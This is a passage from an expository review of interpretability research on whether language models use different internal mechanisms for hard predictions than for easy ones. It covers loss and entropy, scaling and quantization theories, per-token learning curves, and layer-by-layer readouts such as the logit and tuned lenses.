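# Do language models compute hard predictions differently from easy ones?

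## What makes a prediction hard, and what "mechanistically different" could mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Some predictions are nearly certain and correct, while others give almost no probability to the token that actually follows. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out which computations inside a network produce its outputs, have taken many of their best-known examples from predictions that models get right. We don't yet know whether the same explanations hold for other predictions. If hard predictions come from different mechanisms, or use many more parts of the network, easy cases may be a poor guide to them.

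### Loss and entropy

The standard measure of how hard a token is to predict is its loss, also called surprisal. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and 0.01 gives 4.6 nats. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over a huge body of text.

Entropy measures how spread out the predicted distribution is, so it can be computed before the next token is known, unlike loss. Entropy equals the average loss that would result if next tokens occurred exactly as often as the model predicts.

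Loss is spread very unevenly across tokens. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports a model's losses on step-by-step solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. About 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 before the model trained on them, and about 75% did afterwards, with a long tail of hard tokens. Loss and entropy also rank tokens differently. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that in reasoning text, the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability include many words like "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps", while the 1% with the highest entropy are mostly items like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks.

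### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in detail. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream.

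Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. MLP neurons (the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the other half of each layer) each respond to some pattern in the residual stream and add a fixed vector in proportion to how strongly they respond. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the components work by addition, the logit of any token is a sum of contributions, one from each head and neuron plus one from the original token vector. (A normalization step before the unembedding rescales the total.)

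### One context, one computation

Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "located" a probability of 0.01. If the next word is "Paris", the loss is 0.05 nats. If it is "located", as in "located on the Seine", the loss is 4.6 nats, about ninety times as much. The model's computation is the same in the easy case and the hard one, because a single forward pass (one run of the network from bottom to top) produced both probabilities before either word appeared.

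So the computation behind a prediction cannot depend on which token follows. The token does affect the computation one position later, when it has become part of the context, and a study that reads activations from the wrong position will pick up this effect by mistake. The computation can differ only with the context, mainly with the entropy of the next-token distribution. If five tokens including "located" have probability 0.01 each in the France example, the entropy is 0.28 nats, so the context is easy even on the rare occasion when one of those tokens follows and the loss is 4.6. "My favourite city is" would be a hard context, whatever city the writer names.

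If a study sorts tokens by loss and then compares activations, its high-loss group mixes contexts where the model was uncertain with contexts where it was confident but the writer did something unusual. Any difference in activations between the high-loss and low-loss groups must come from the contexts.

Models also spend the same amount of computation on every token, however difficult it is (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026, *What Does a Token Cost?*). Saying that a hard prediction "uses more of the network" must therefore mean that more of that computation affects the output.

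One reply to the same-forward-pass argument is that many explanations in interpretability target a particular output token, and those explanations change with the token. The simplest is direct logit attribution, which multiplies what one component added to the residual stream by the unembedding vector of the chosen token. A head might raise the logit for "Paris" and lower the one for "located", so its score depends on which token the researcher chooses. A contrastive version scores the component on its contribution to the difference between the two logits.

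Attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced, also depend on the target token. They map the influence between learned features to explain how a model arrives at that token on one prompt. A graph for "located" and a graph for "Paris" would look different even though both draw on identical activations. The reply is therefore right about explanations, but it does not affect the argument about computation.

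PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* documents an open-source program for drawing attribution graphs. By default, the program traces only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 95% or it has traced ten. In the France example, "Paris" reaches 95% alone, so the graph would leave out "located" unless the user asked for it.

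### Where high loss comes from

For a given context, let p be the distribution of next words that human writers would produce and q the model's prediction. Then, on average over what writers do:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text itself, and no model's cross-entropy can be lower. The KL divergence measures how far the model's prediction is from the true distribution, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Arora and Goyal (2023) call this divergence excess entropy in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*.

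Predicting a fair coin flip has an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it from the entropy of the text. In Arora and Goyal's example, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a human reader is sure who feared violence. Language models from around 2016 gave the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability, so their loss was also 0.69 nats, but all of it was excess. We can't tell from the loss on a single word how much is entropy and how much is excess.

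Much of the loss on ordinary text is unavoidable. Arora and Goyal quote a formula for the loss of the Chinchilla models, which adds a constant of 1.61 for the entropy of language to two terms that shrink as the model and its training data grow. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86, so the constant makes up roughly 87% of it. The constant depends on how the model splits text into tokens, but a set of high-loss tokens from the web probably still includes many that are inherently unpredictable.

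Researchers call uncertainty from randomness in the text *aleatoric* and uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic*. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, so a model that is unsure about it lacks a fact. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, and more training can't make a model certain which one comes next.

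They also tested whether a model's activations differ between the two kinds of uncertainty, using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They attributed LLaMA 7B's uncertainty to missing knowledge when LLaMA 65B was nearly sure, and to randomness when LLaMA 65B was also uncertain. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the 7B model's activations, to distinguish the two cases. The probes reached an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on Wikipedia still scored above 0.8 on code.

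The researchers also trained the probes within narrow bands of the small model's own entropy, so the probes could not simply read off entropy. Two contexts with the same entropy can therefore differ inside the network. The task was an easy version, though. It left out intermediate cases and counted anything the 65B model did not know as randomness. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training (2025)* adds that missing knowledge is more closely associated with loss than with entropy, and that the reverse holds for randomness.

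Rare words are another source of difficulty. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) notes that they often carry the important content of a sentence and that models predict them less accurately. Rarity overlaps with missing knowledge, since a model has seen few examples of either the word or the fact. The two are still different, because the last piece of a rare name can be trivial to predict once the model has the first pieces.

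Some predictions are hard because they require multi-step reasoning, where the answer follows from the context but only after some work. Loss is a poor measure of that work. *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) argues that the size of a reduction in loss is a poor indicator of how much computation it took. A string of random tokens has the highest possible loss but gives the model nothing to compute. Working out the rules of an unknown formal language from examples in the prompt takes real computation, and lowers the loss if it succeeds. Low loss can also have an unusual origin, as when the model has memorized the text.

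The last source of difficulty is unfamiliar input, text unlike anything in the training data. The model may lack the facts, the vocabulary and any useful procedure all at once, and its prediction may or may not have high entropy.

### Three hypotheses

The *weaker-evidence hypothesis* is the most conservative account of what happens inside the network when a prediction is hard. Under this hypothesis, the same heads and neurons do the same jobs as in an easy case, but their contributions are smaller or support different tokens, so the logits end up closer together. For example, a model would look up the capital of Burkina Faso with the same machinery it uses for France, but its top answer would have a smaller lead over the alternatives.

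Language models have part of the machinery this needs. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which write into directions of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. These neurons make the residual vector longer, so the final normalization scales it down more and all the logits shrink. This lowers the model's confidence but leaves the ranking of the candidates mostly unchanged.

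The *diffuse hypothesis* is that hard contexts involve more mechanisms than easy ones, each contributing a little to the result. This would make it harder to explain a model through circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a given behaviour. A circuit could account for nearly everything the model does on easy prompts but miss most of what matters on hard ones.

The *fallback hypothesis* is that the network has no suitable mechanism for the context and its output moves towards a default. It comes from work mainly on image classifiers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets, one of them text, with inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The predictions moved towards the best answer a network could give without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the base rate of each label.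 In the networks they examined more closely, unfamiliar inputs produced activations that fitted the weights poorly and shrank from layer to layer, until the network's built-in constants dominated the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network.

For next-token prediction, the best answer without seeing the context is each token's frequency in the training text. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in the unembedding matrix encodes these frequencies, in all four model families they examined. They split the final vector into a part along that direction, with size λ, and a remainder that carries what the context contributes. The predicted probability of a token w then takes the form:

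p(w | context) ∝ frequency(w)^λ × L(w)

Here L(w) is the contribution of the context. Word frequency counts fully at λ = 1 and not at all at λ = 0. λ is small after "In the Louvre, we can find the" and larger after "In this world, we can find the". In Llama-3.1-70B, λ falls below zero when there is plenty of context, so common words lose probability.

This is good evidence that language models have a default and rely on it when the context offers little information, but it gives less support to the hypothesis that they have run out of suitable mechanisms. Any sensible predictor gives base rates more weight when it has less information, and a λ that rises smoothly fits the weaker-evidence hypothesis almost as well as it fits this one.

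The hypotheses differ on how breadth, the number of parts of the network that a prediction depends on, should change as predictions get harder. If hard predictions rest on weaker evidence, breadth should stay about the same. It should rise if they use the network more diffusely, and fall if they rely on a fallback. Each hypothesis could also be true of a different kind of difficulty, and an average over all hard tokens would then hide the differences between them.

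### Measuring breadth

Researchers have no agreed measure of breadth. The candidates include:

- the settling layer, the first layer from which the model's provisional prediction no longer changes;
- the smallest subgraph, the share of the network's connections that is enough to reproduce its output;
- the smallest sufficient model, the cheapest in a panel of models that predicts the same token;
- the divergence between the full model's prediction and that of a shallow shortcut;
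- the effective dimension of the activations, roughly how many independent directions they spread over;
- the number of active features in a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features), along with the part it fails to reproduce;
- the effect of ablation, the change in output after a researcher removes a component or fixes it at its average value;
- the size of an attribution graph, and how much of the influence in it runs through unexplained error.

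These measures capture different things. The settling layer measures depth, while the smallest sufficient model is a different network. A measure that requires reproducing the whole output distribution may also favour the diffuse hypothesis from the start, because a spread-out distribution has more probabilities to get right.

Word frequency can distort any of them. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) measured how large a subgraph is needed to approximate the output in ten models. Subgraph size rose with entropy (average correlation 0.22) and fell with the frequency of the model's top predicted token (correlations between −0.22 and −0.45). Frequency was at least as good a predictor as uncertainty, so a study that compares hard and easy tokens without matching them for frequency may be measuring how common the words are.

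Position in the text is another confound, because the first tokens of a passage have little context before them. Liu and colleagues found that λ starts high in Wikipedia passages and falls quickly. When they shuffled the tokens of each passage to separate position from information, λ stayed high throughout. When they spliced in a second article at token 100 or 200, λ jumped back up. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured loss on human text mostly after the first 128 tokens and found it flat or slightly falling, so position seems to matter mostly near the beginning.

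A model can be confidently wrong or hesitantly right, so correctness and confidence also need to be measured separately. Entropy matches average loss only in a well-calibrated model, and Cao and colleagues found that entropy is too low in the largest models with instruction tuning (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Results also depend on which tokens are tested. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often their interpretable substitute for a model gave the same next token as the original. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded its errors and its most confident predictions. The substitute agreed with the original on about half of these tokens.

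A model may answer correctly without using the expected mechanism. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on pairs of sentences that differ in one decisive word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The models could score well at preferring the right sentence, but on pairs of this kind the decisive words accounted for at most half of the difference in how well the models predicted the two sentences.

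## Learning curves: how individual tokens become easy

A token that a small model predicts badly can be easy for a larger model, or for the same model later in training. The token's learning curve shows how its loss falls with model size or training. Researchers can draw these curves from a model's outputs alone, and some have used a curve's shape to infer how many separate skills a prediction needs.

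### Skills as discrete units

Loss averaged over many tokens falls smoothly as models grow. It follows a power law, so each doubling in size removes about the same percentage of the reducible loss. But particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed one explanation for both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in discrete units, or quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers, and that a model has either learned a given unit or not. They also suppose that models learn the most frequently useful units first, and that these frequencies follow a power law.

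Number the units from most to least used, and let p_k be the share of tokens that need unit k, with p_k proportional to k^−(α+1). In the simplest version each token needs just one unit, and its loss is b before the model learns that unit and a afterwards. A model with the first n units then has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose unit the model still lacks, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−α. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice as large holds twice as many units, so loss also follows a power law in model size. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in real language models. At that value, a model needs about 4,200 times as many units to halve its removable loss.

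They tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 tasks, some much more common than others. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contain an odd number of ones. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, with common tasks mostly dropping first, and the average over all tasks fell smoothly. The theory predicted an exponent of about 0.29 for loss against training steps, but the networks had about 0.45. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates this exponent. Because the dataset was built from discrete tasks, the experiment doesn't show whether language also consists of discrete tasks.

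### One drop or several

To study language models, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a series of models that EleutherAI trained at different sizes on the same text. They recorded the loss of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but those tokens contributed little to the average loss. The average came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats).

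Some tokens had a high loss in every model below a certain size and a low loss above it. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens *monogenic*, after traits that depend on a single gene, because one unit would explain the drop. Most tokens improved at several sizes. The researchers call these *polygenic* because they assume that several units each lower the loss a little. The two categories are the ends of a spectrum.

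They caution that a sharp drop between two model sizes could be noise, because each size was trained only once, and averaging over several runs might have produced a smooth decline. They also concede that a smooth underlying process might explain gradual improvement more simply than many hidden steps.

The same paper describes a method for finding the units themselves. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, changing that part should affect both, so the method groups tokens whose losses have similar gradients (how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter). Many of the groups made sense, including one of different numbers that all continued a numerical sequence.

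But the researchers ran this only on tokens that each model already predicted well. The cut-off was a loss of 0.1 nats for the smallest Pythia model and 1 bit (0.69 nats) for a second small model, trained on simple stories. They reasoned that if a model can't predict a token, it has no mechanism for them to find, and that very easy tokens were more likely to be monogenic. This is sensible for a first attempt, but it means that the most direct evidence for units in language comes entirely from easy tokens.

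### Stepwise learning in larger models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens on a much larger scale, with more than 110 training runs, models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training text. They considered three possible sources of the power law:

- the training process as a whole, including its schedule and its noise;
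- the individual tokens, if the loss on each one follows a power law;
- the timing, if models learn different tokens at different points.

The evidence favours timing. In the examples compared across three runs with different random seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same point each time, which noise would not explain. The individual curves stayed high, dropped over a fairly short interval and then levelled off, so they did not look like power laws. The agreement between runs partly answers the worry about noise in the Pythia results, although the repeated runs covered training time and not model size.

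To measure the timing, Wang and colleagues fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

loss(t) ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), τ is the moment when the loss is halfway down, and λ sets how abrupt the fall is. The researchers then replaced each token's drop with an average drop, keeping only the time at which it occurred. This was enough to reproduce how fast the overall loss fell, whether they varied training steps, data or model size. In a check on small models with different data and tokenizers, the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in that speed. The tokens that models learned late tended to be rare words, code, and tokens whose prediction depends on a long stretch of earlier text.

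For more control, they trained an eight-layer transformer on a synthetic task, arithmetic modulo 23, with expressions of length 1 to 10, and scored only the answer. The model learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. With all lengths equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line, so the shape of the overall curve did depend on the mix of difficulties. They also trained a second model on mostly short expressions. The two models learned 5,955 of the same test examples within the measured period, in a similar order (a correlation of 0.87), but the order was less consistent for the examples learned late.

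Learning times were also useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model on real text, giving it more of the samples whose tokens were due to be learned in the next stretch of training. Its validation loss fell 11% faster.

These results don't show that each token's loss drops only once, because a sigmoid has a single drop by construction. The researchers say they use it to extract the "dominant" learning event. If a token's loss fell in three stages, the fit would capture the largest or merge the stages into one. So their result is compatible with Michaud and colleagues' finding that most tokens improve at several scales.

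### A token that needs three units

Suppose a model reads "312 + 456 =" and has a single token for every number from 000 to 999. The answer is 768. There is nothing to carry, so one unit computes the last digit, another the middle digit and a third the first digit. The model learns these units at training steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Before it learns any of them, it spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000 numbers, and the loss is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Each unit cuts the number of candidates to a tenth and lowers the loss by ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

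In another version of the task, three units each retrieve a different number from memory, and the answer is the last three digits of their sum. Knowing two of the numbers doesn't help the model predict the answer, because the third could be anything. So the loss stays at 6.9 until the model has learned all three units.

| Training step | Units learned | Loss when each unit fixes one digit | Loss when the answer needs all three numbers |
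|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1,000 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| After 100,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The learning curve for the digit task has several steps, so the token looks polygenic. The curve for the retrieval task has one sharp drop, so the token looks monogenic, although it needs just as many units. Wang and colleagues assume something close to the retrieval case when they explain why learning times vary so much. In their explanation, a token becomes easy only when the model has learned all the regularities needed to predict it.

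Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a small network whose loss fell in real steps. Each of their tasks combined two yes-or-no values, and the answer was "no" only if both values were "yes". Once the network could compute one of the values, it could determine the answer whenever that value was "no". When the value was "yes", both answers were equally likely, so the average loss would be half a bit (0.35 nats). On the task they highlight, the loss levelled off at almost exactly that value, then fell sharply when the network learned to compute the other one.

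### What the theory implies about breadth

In the digit example, the token is hardest when the model has no relevant units and easiest when it has all three. A token can therefore be hard because the model lacks the relevant units, and in that case fewer mechanisms contribute to the prediction. The prediction also has high entropy.

This resembles the fallback hypothesis. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues consider a version of their theory in which a model without the right unit assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, whatever the context.

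Comparing different tokens in one model can give the opposite result. Suppose a model has learned 90% of all units, tokens draw on units at random, and each missing unit adds 2.3 nats. Tokens that need one unit then average 0.9 active units and a loss of 0.23 nats, while tokens that need ten average 9 active units and a loss of 2.3 nats. If we sorted all these tokens by loss, the hard ones would seem to use far more of the network, as the diffuse hypothesis predicts. Yet among the ten-unit tokens alone, the harder ones would have fewer active units. The theory therefore makes no single prediction about breadth and difficulty. A study would have to compare tokens that need the same number of units, and nobody knows how to count those from the outside. Tokens that are hard because the text itself is random complicate the comparison further, since no unit would help with them.

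Units may also differ in size. Minniti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers out as English words and split its learning into candidate units. Units learned later were less frequent, and their parameter updates were spread over more groups of MLP neurons. This spread is a rough proxy for size, and the model was tiny, but the result suggests that a rare skill could occupy more of the network than a common one. If so, a hard prediction could rely on fewer units and still involve more neurons.

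A model may lack some skills because its architecture has no compact way to implement them. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared transformers with a hybrid design that can express more kinds of computation, and the hybrid needed less data to reach the same loss. To explain this, they extended the quantization model to cover skills that an architecture can't express. They suggest that a network might approximate such a skill with a large lookup table, which would take more parameters and examples to learn, or might never learn it fully. Their measurements gave no clear sign that the hybrid would reach a lower loss than a transformer if both had unlimited data and parameters. This fits best with skills that transformers learn slowly but do eventually learn, although they warn against relying on the exact numbers.

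### What loss curves leave open

All these arguments infer mechanisms from outputs, and other mechanisms could produce the same outputs. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may replace the methods of smaller ones instead of adding to them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, when many build on others. It also objects that the units researchers find afterwards often don't correspond to anything interpretable.

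Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* offers a rival account of the power law that doesn't require discrete skills. It attributes part of the loss to interference, which arises because models store many more features than their vectors have dimensions, and argues that layers reduce error mainly by averaging. If that is right, a token's loss could drop at several model sizes simply because each larger model has less interference and more layers to average over. We then couldn't infer from the number of drops how many mechanisms the token uses.

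A sharp drop in a token's loss is just as ambiguous, because it could come from one new unit, from the last of several, or from the model memorizing the passage.

Even a correct history of learning would not tell us how a trained model makes its predictions. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues gave networks simple tasks and harder ones that could build on them. When the two kinds were about equally common, the networks learned the simple tasks first and appeared to reuse them. When the harder tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them first, apparently through a direct shortcut. The same task can therefore become easy in different ways, and telling them apart requires measurements inside the network, such as how sparse its hidden states are at different stages of training.

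## Layer-by-layer readouts: whether hard predictions take more layers

Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so researchers can stop at any layer and check which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. If hard predictions need more processing, their answers should appear in later layers. Several studies report this pattern, but two that compared easy and hard problems found no sign that models use more layers on the hard ones.

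### Reading a prediction from the middle of a model

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the residual vector h_l after layer l and applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix W_U:

p_l = softmax(W_U × Norm(h_l))

The unembedding matrix was trained on final-layer vectors, though, and earlier layers may store information in a different format, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023), tries to correct for this by adding a small linear translator at each layer. Researchers train each translator so that the prediction read from its layer matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible.

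The two lenses can give opposite results for the early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that the top-ranked predictions in early layers were mostly rare tokens with the logit lens and mostly very common ones with the tuned lens. They think the logit lens fails to decode vectors from early layers.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) places the settling layer where the leading token stops changing. Other studies use the first layer where the final answer takes the lead, or the first where the whole distribution comes close to the final one. These layers can be far apart. Suppose an eight-layer model with a three-token vocabulary has read "The capital of France is". The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final distribution, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

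| Layer | "Paris" | "the" | "located" | Distance from final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |

"Paris" first becomes the top prediction at layer 4. "Located" replaces it at layer 5, but "Paris" is on top again from layer 6 onward, so the settling layer is 6. If a distance below 0.5 counts as settled, the settling layer is instead 3, where "the" is still three times as likely as "Paris".

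### Early guesses and later corrections

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points as input. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top-ranked tokens had changed by the last layer. Common words rank first in the early layers, and words that fit the context replace them later, a pattern the researchers call *guess-then-refine*.

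Calling the early readouts guesses may be too strong. When a vector contains nothing useful, a tuned-lens translator does best by outputting average token frequencies, so these readouts may only mean that the first layers have incorporated little context. Gupta and colleagues checked for bias by training a lens with "the" weighted a thousand times less, and "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers. This makes a training artefact less likely, but it doesn't show that the model uses these common words for anything.

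They also recorded the layer at which the model's final choice first became the top-ranked token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this was around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. This gap could reflect word frequency rather than difficulty. Function words are usually easier to predict, but they are also more common, and Gupta and colleagues did not match the words for frequency. The readout starts from common words, so it will be right almost immediately whenever the answer is "the", however much work the prediction took.

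Their results on factual questions are better evidence, because names are rarely among the most common tokens. When Pythia-6.9B gave a correct answer three tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Each token makes the next one easier to predict, and the easier tokens emerged in earlier layers.

In wrong answers, the later tokens still emerged at earlier layers than the first, but the first token of a long answer no longer took more layers than a one-token answer. So a model can get a question wrong without using extra layers. The researchers suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort.

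Depth is also related to the learning curves of the previous section. Belrose and colleagues found that the later in training a model learned an answer, the more layers it tended to need to converge on that answer. The correlation was positive on every task they examined, and it was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, had earlier proposed this kind of depth as a measure of difficulty in image classifiers.

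Part of the link between depth and difficulty comes from how researchers define settling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures the layer at which the entropy of the logit-lens prediction falls below a threshold. It proves that a prediction must have passed this threshold by the layer where it is concentrated on one token. If the final distribution is spread out, the entropy may never fall that far. The settling layer has a similar problem. When the top two candidates end up with probabilities of 0.21 and 0.20, a tiny adjustment in the last layer can swap them, and the token then counts as settling there.

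Late settling is also common among tokens in general. Hu used the logit lens on six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters while they responded to nine prompts. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. Hu didn't compare settling with loss. But the models always generated their most likely token, and some produced very repetitive text, so many of the late-settling tokens were probably easy.

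### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use late settling to measure how much effort a model puts into an answer. With the logit lens, they find the first layer where the divergence from the final distribution is at most 0.5. If that layer is at or beyond 85% of the model's depth, they call the token a *deep-thinking token*. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in an answer:

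deep-thinking ratio = number of deep-thinking tokens / number of tokens in the answer

The rule uses only the first layer where the prediction comes close to the final one, even if the prediction later moves away, as it does at layer 5 in the table above.

In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, predictions of words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers. Predictions of tokens after "+" or "=" settled in late layers, as did the prediction of the answer, "13". When the model repeated "13" later in the text, the prediction settled in an earlier layer than before. We would expect this if working out a number takes more layers than copying it.

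In the main test, which concerned whole answers, Chen and colleagues had eight variants of GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 each answer every question in four benchmarks 25 times. Three of the benchmarks were mathematics competitions, and the fourth was a set of graduate-level science questions. They sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with each group's accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and was negative in only two. When they used answer length instead of the ratio, the correlation averaged −0.594.

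Each of these correlations is calculated from five data points, so the individual figures are noisy. They also depend on the distance measure. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME competition, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence changed the correlation from 0.869 to −0.698.

The ratio was higher in correct answers, so even at face value, the result doesn't show that harder problems use more layers. Accuracy also tended to rise with the model's confidence, so the late-settling tokens in correct answers don't look like signs of uncertainty. When GPT-OSS-120B ran at a higher reasoning setting, its accuracy improved but its ratio fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spread its work over more tokens.

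Dividing by answer length makes a large difference in the paper's two sample answers. A wrong answer to a geometry problem had 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% were deep-thinking tokens, while a correct one had 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% were. The wrong answer therefore had a lower ratio but contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many as the correct one.

### Comparisons with human difficulty

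People's errors and response times measure difficulty independently of the model. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 18 language models and two image models across six domains. Some of the questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. The researchers recorded the layer from which the right answer stayed ahead of the wrong one, and this layer generally came later when the wrong answer was tempting. In the middle layers of OLMo 2 13B, the tempting cities scored higher on average than the correct capitals, but the capitals scored higher in later layers. In Llama 3.1 405B, the capitals scored higher throughout, so a question that takes many layers in one model may take very few in another.

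In many cases, such measures predicted human accuracy and response times better than the model's final output did alone. But if a model never preferred the right answer at any layer, the researchers assigned the question to the last layer, so questions that a model got wrong counted as the slowest by definition.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, separated depth from loss. They used the tuned lens to track the loss on each word through the layers, then calculated where along the way most of the change happened:

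D = Σ v_i |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ |s_i − s_(i−1)|

Here s_i is the loss at layer i, and v_i is the position of that step in the model, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A low D means the loss changed mostly in the early layers. Two words can end with the same loss but have quite different values of D.

They compared D with reading times for 81,957 words from eight English datasets, using ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. People read words with a high D more slowly than equally surprising words with a low D. The effect was small. Adding D improved the prediction of reading times by 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word, about a third as much as adding entropy did. The improvement varied between datasets, and its average was not clearly above zero when the eight were treated as a sample (0.07, p = 0.37). In seven of the eight datasets, D did better than a version with the layers shuffled, so the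 order of the layers seems to carry some information. Depth is therefore distinct from loss, although reading times don't show what the model is doing in the extra layers.

### Effective depth on harder problems

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) changed the model's computation as well as reading from it. They skipped one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the layers after it and almost none on the processing of later tokens. These second-half layers still mattered for the current prediction, but they seemed to adjust the next-token probabilities without producing results for other layers to build on.

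To see whether harder problems used later layers, the researchers calculated a *depth score*. This is the average layer number, with each layer l weighted by e_l, its effect on the processing of later tokens:

depth score = Σ (l × e_l) / Σ e_l

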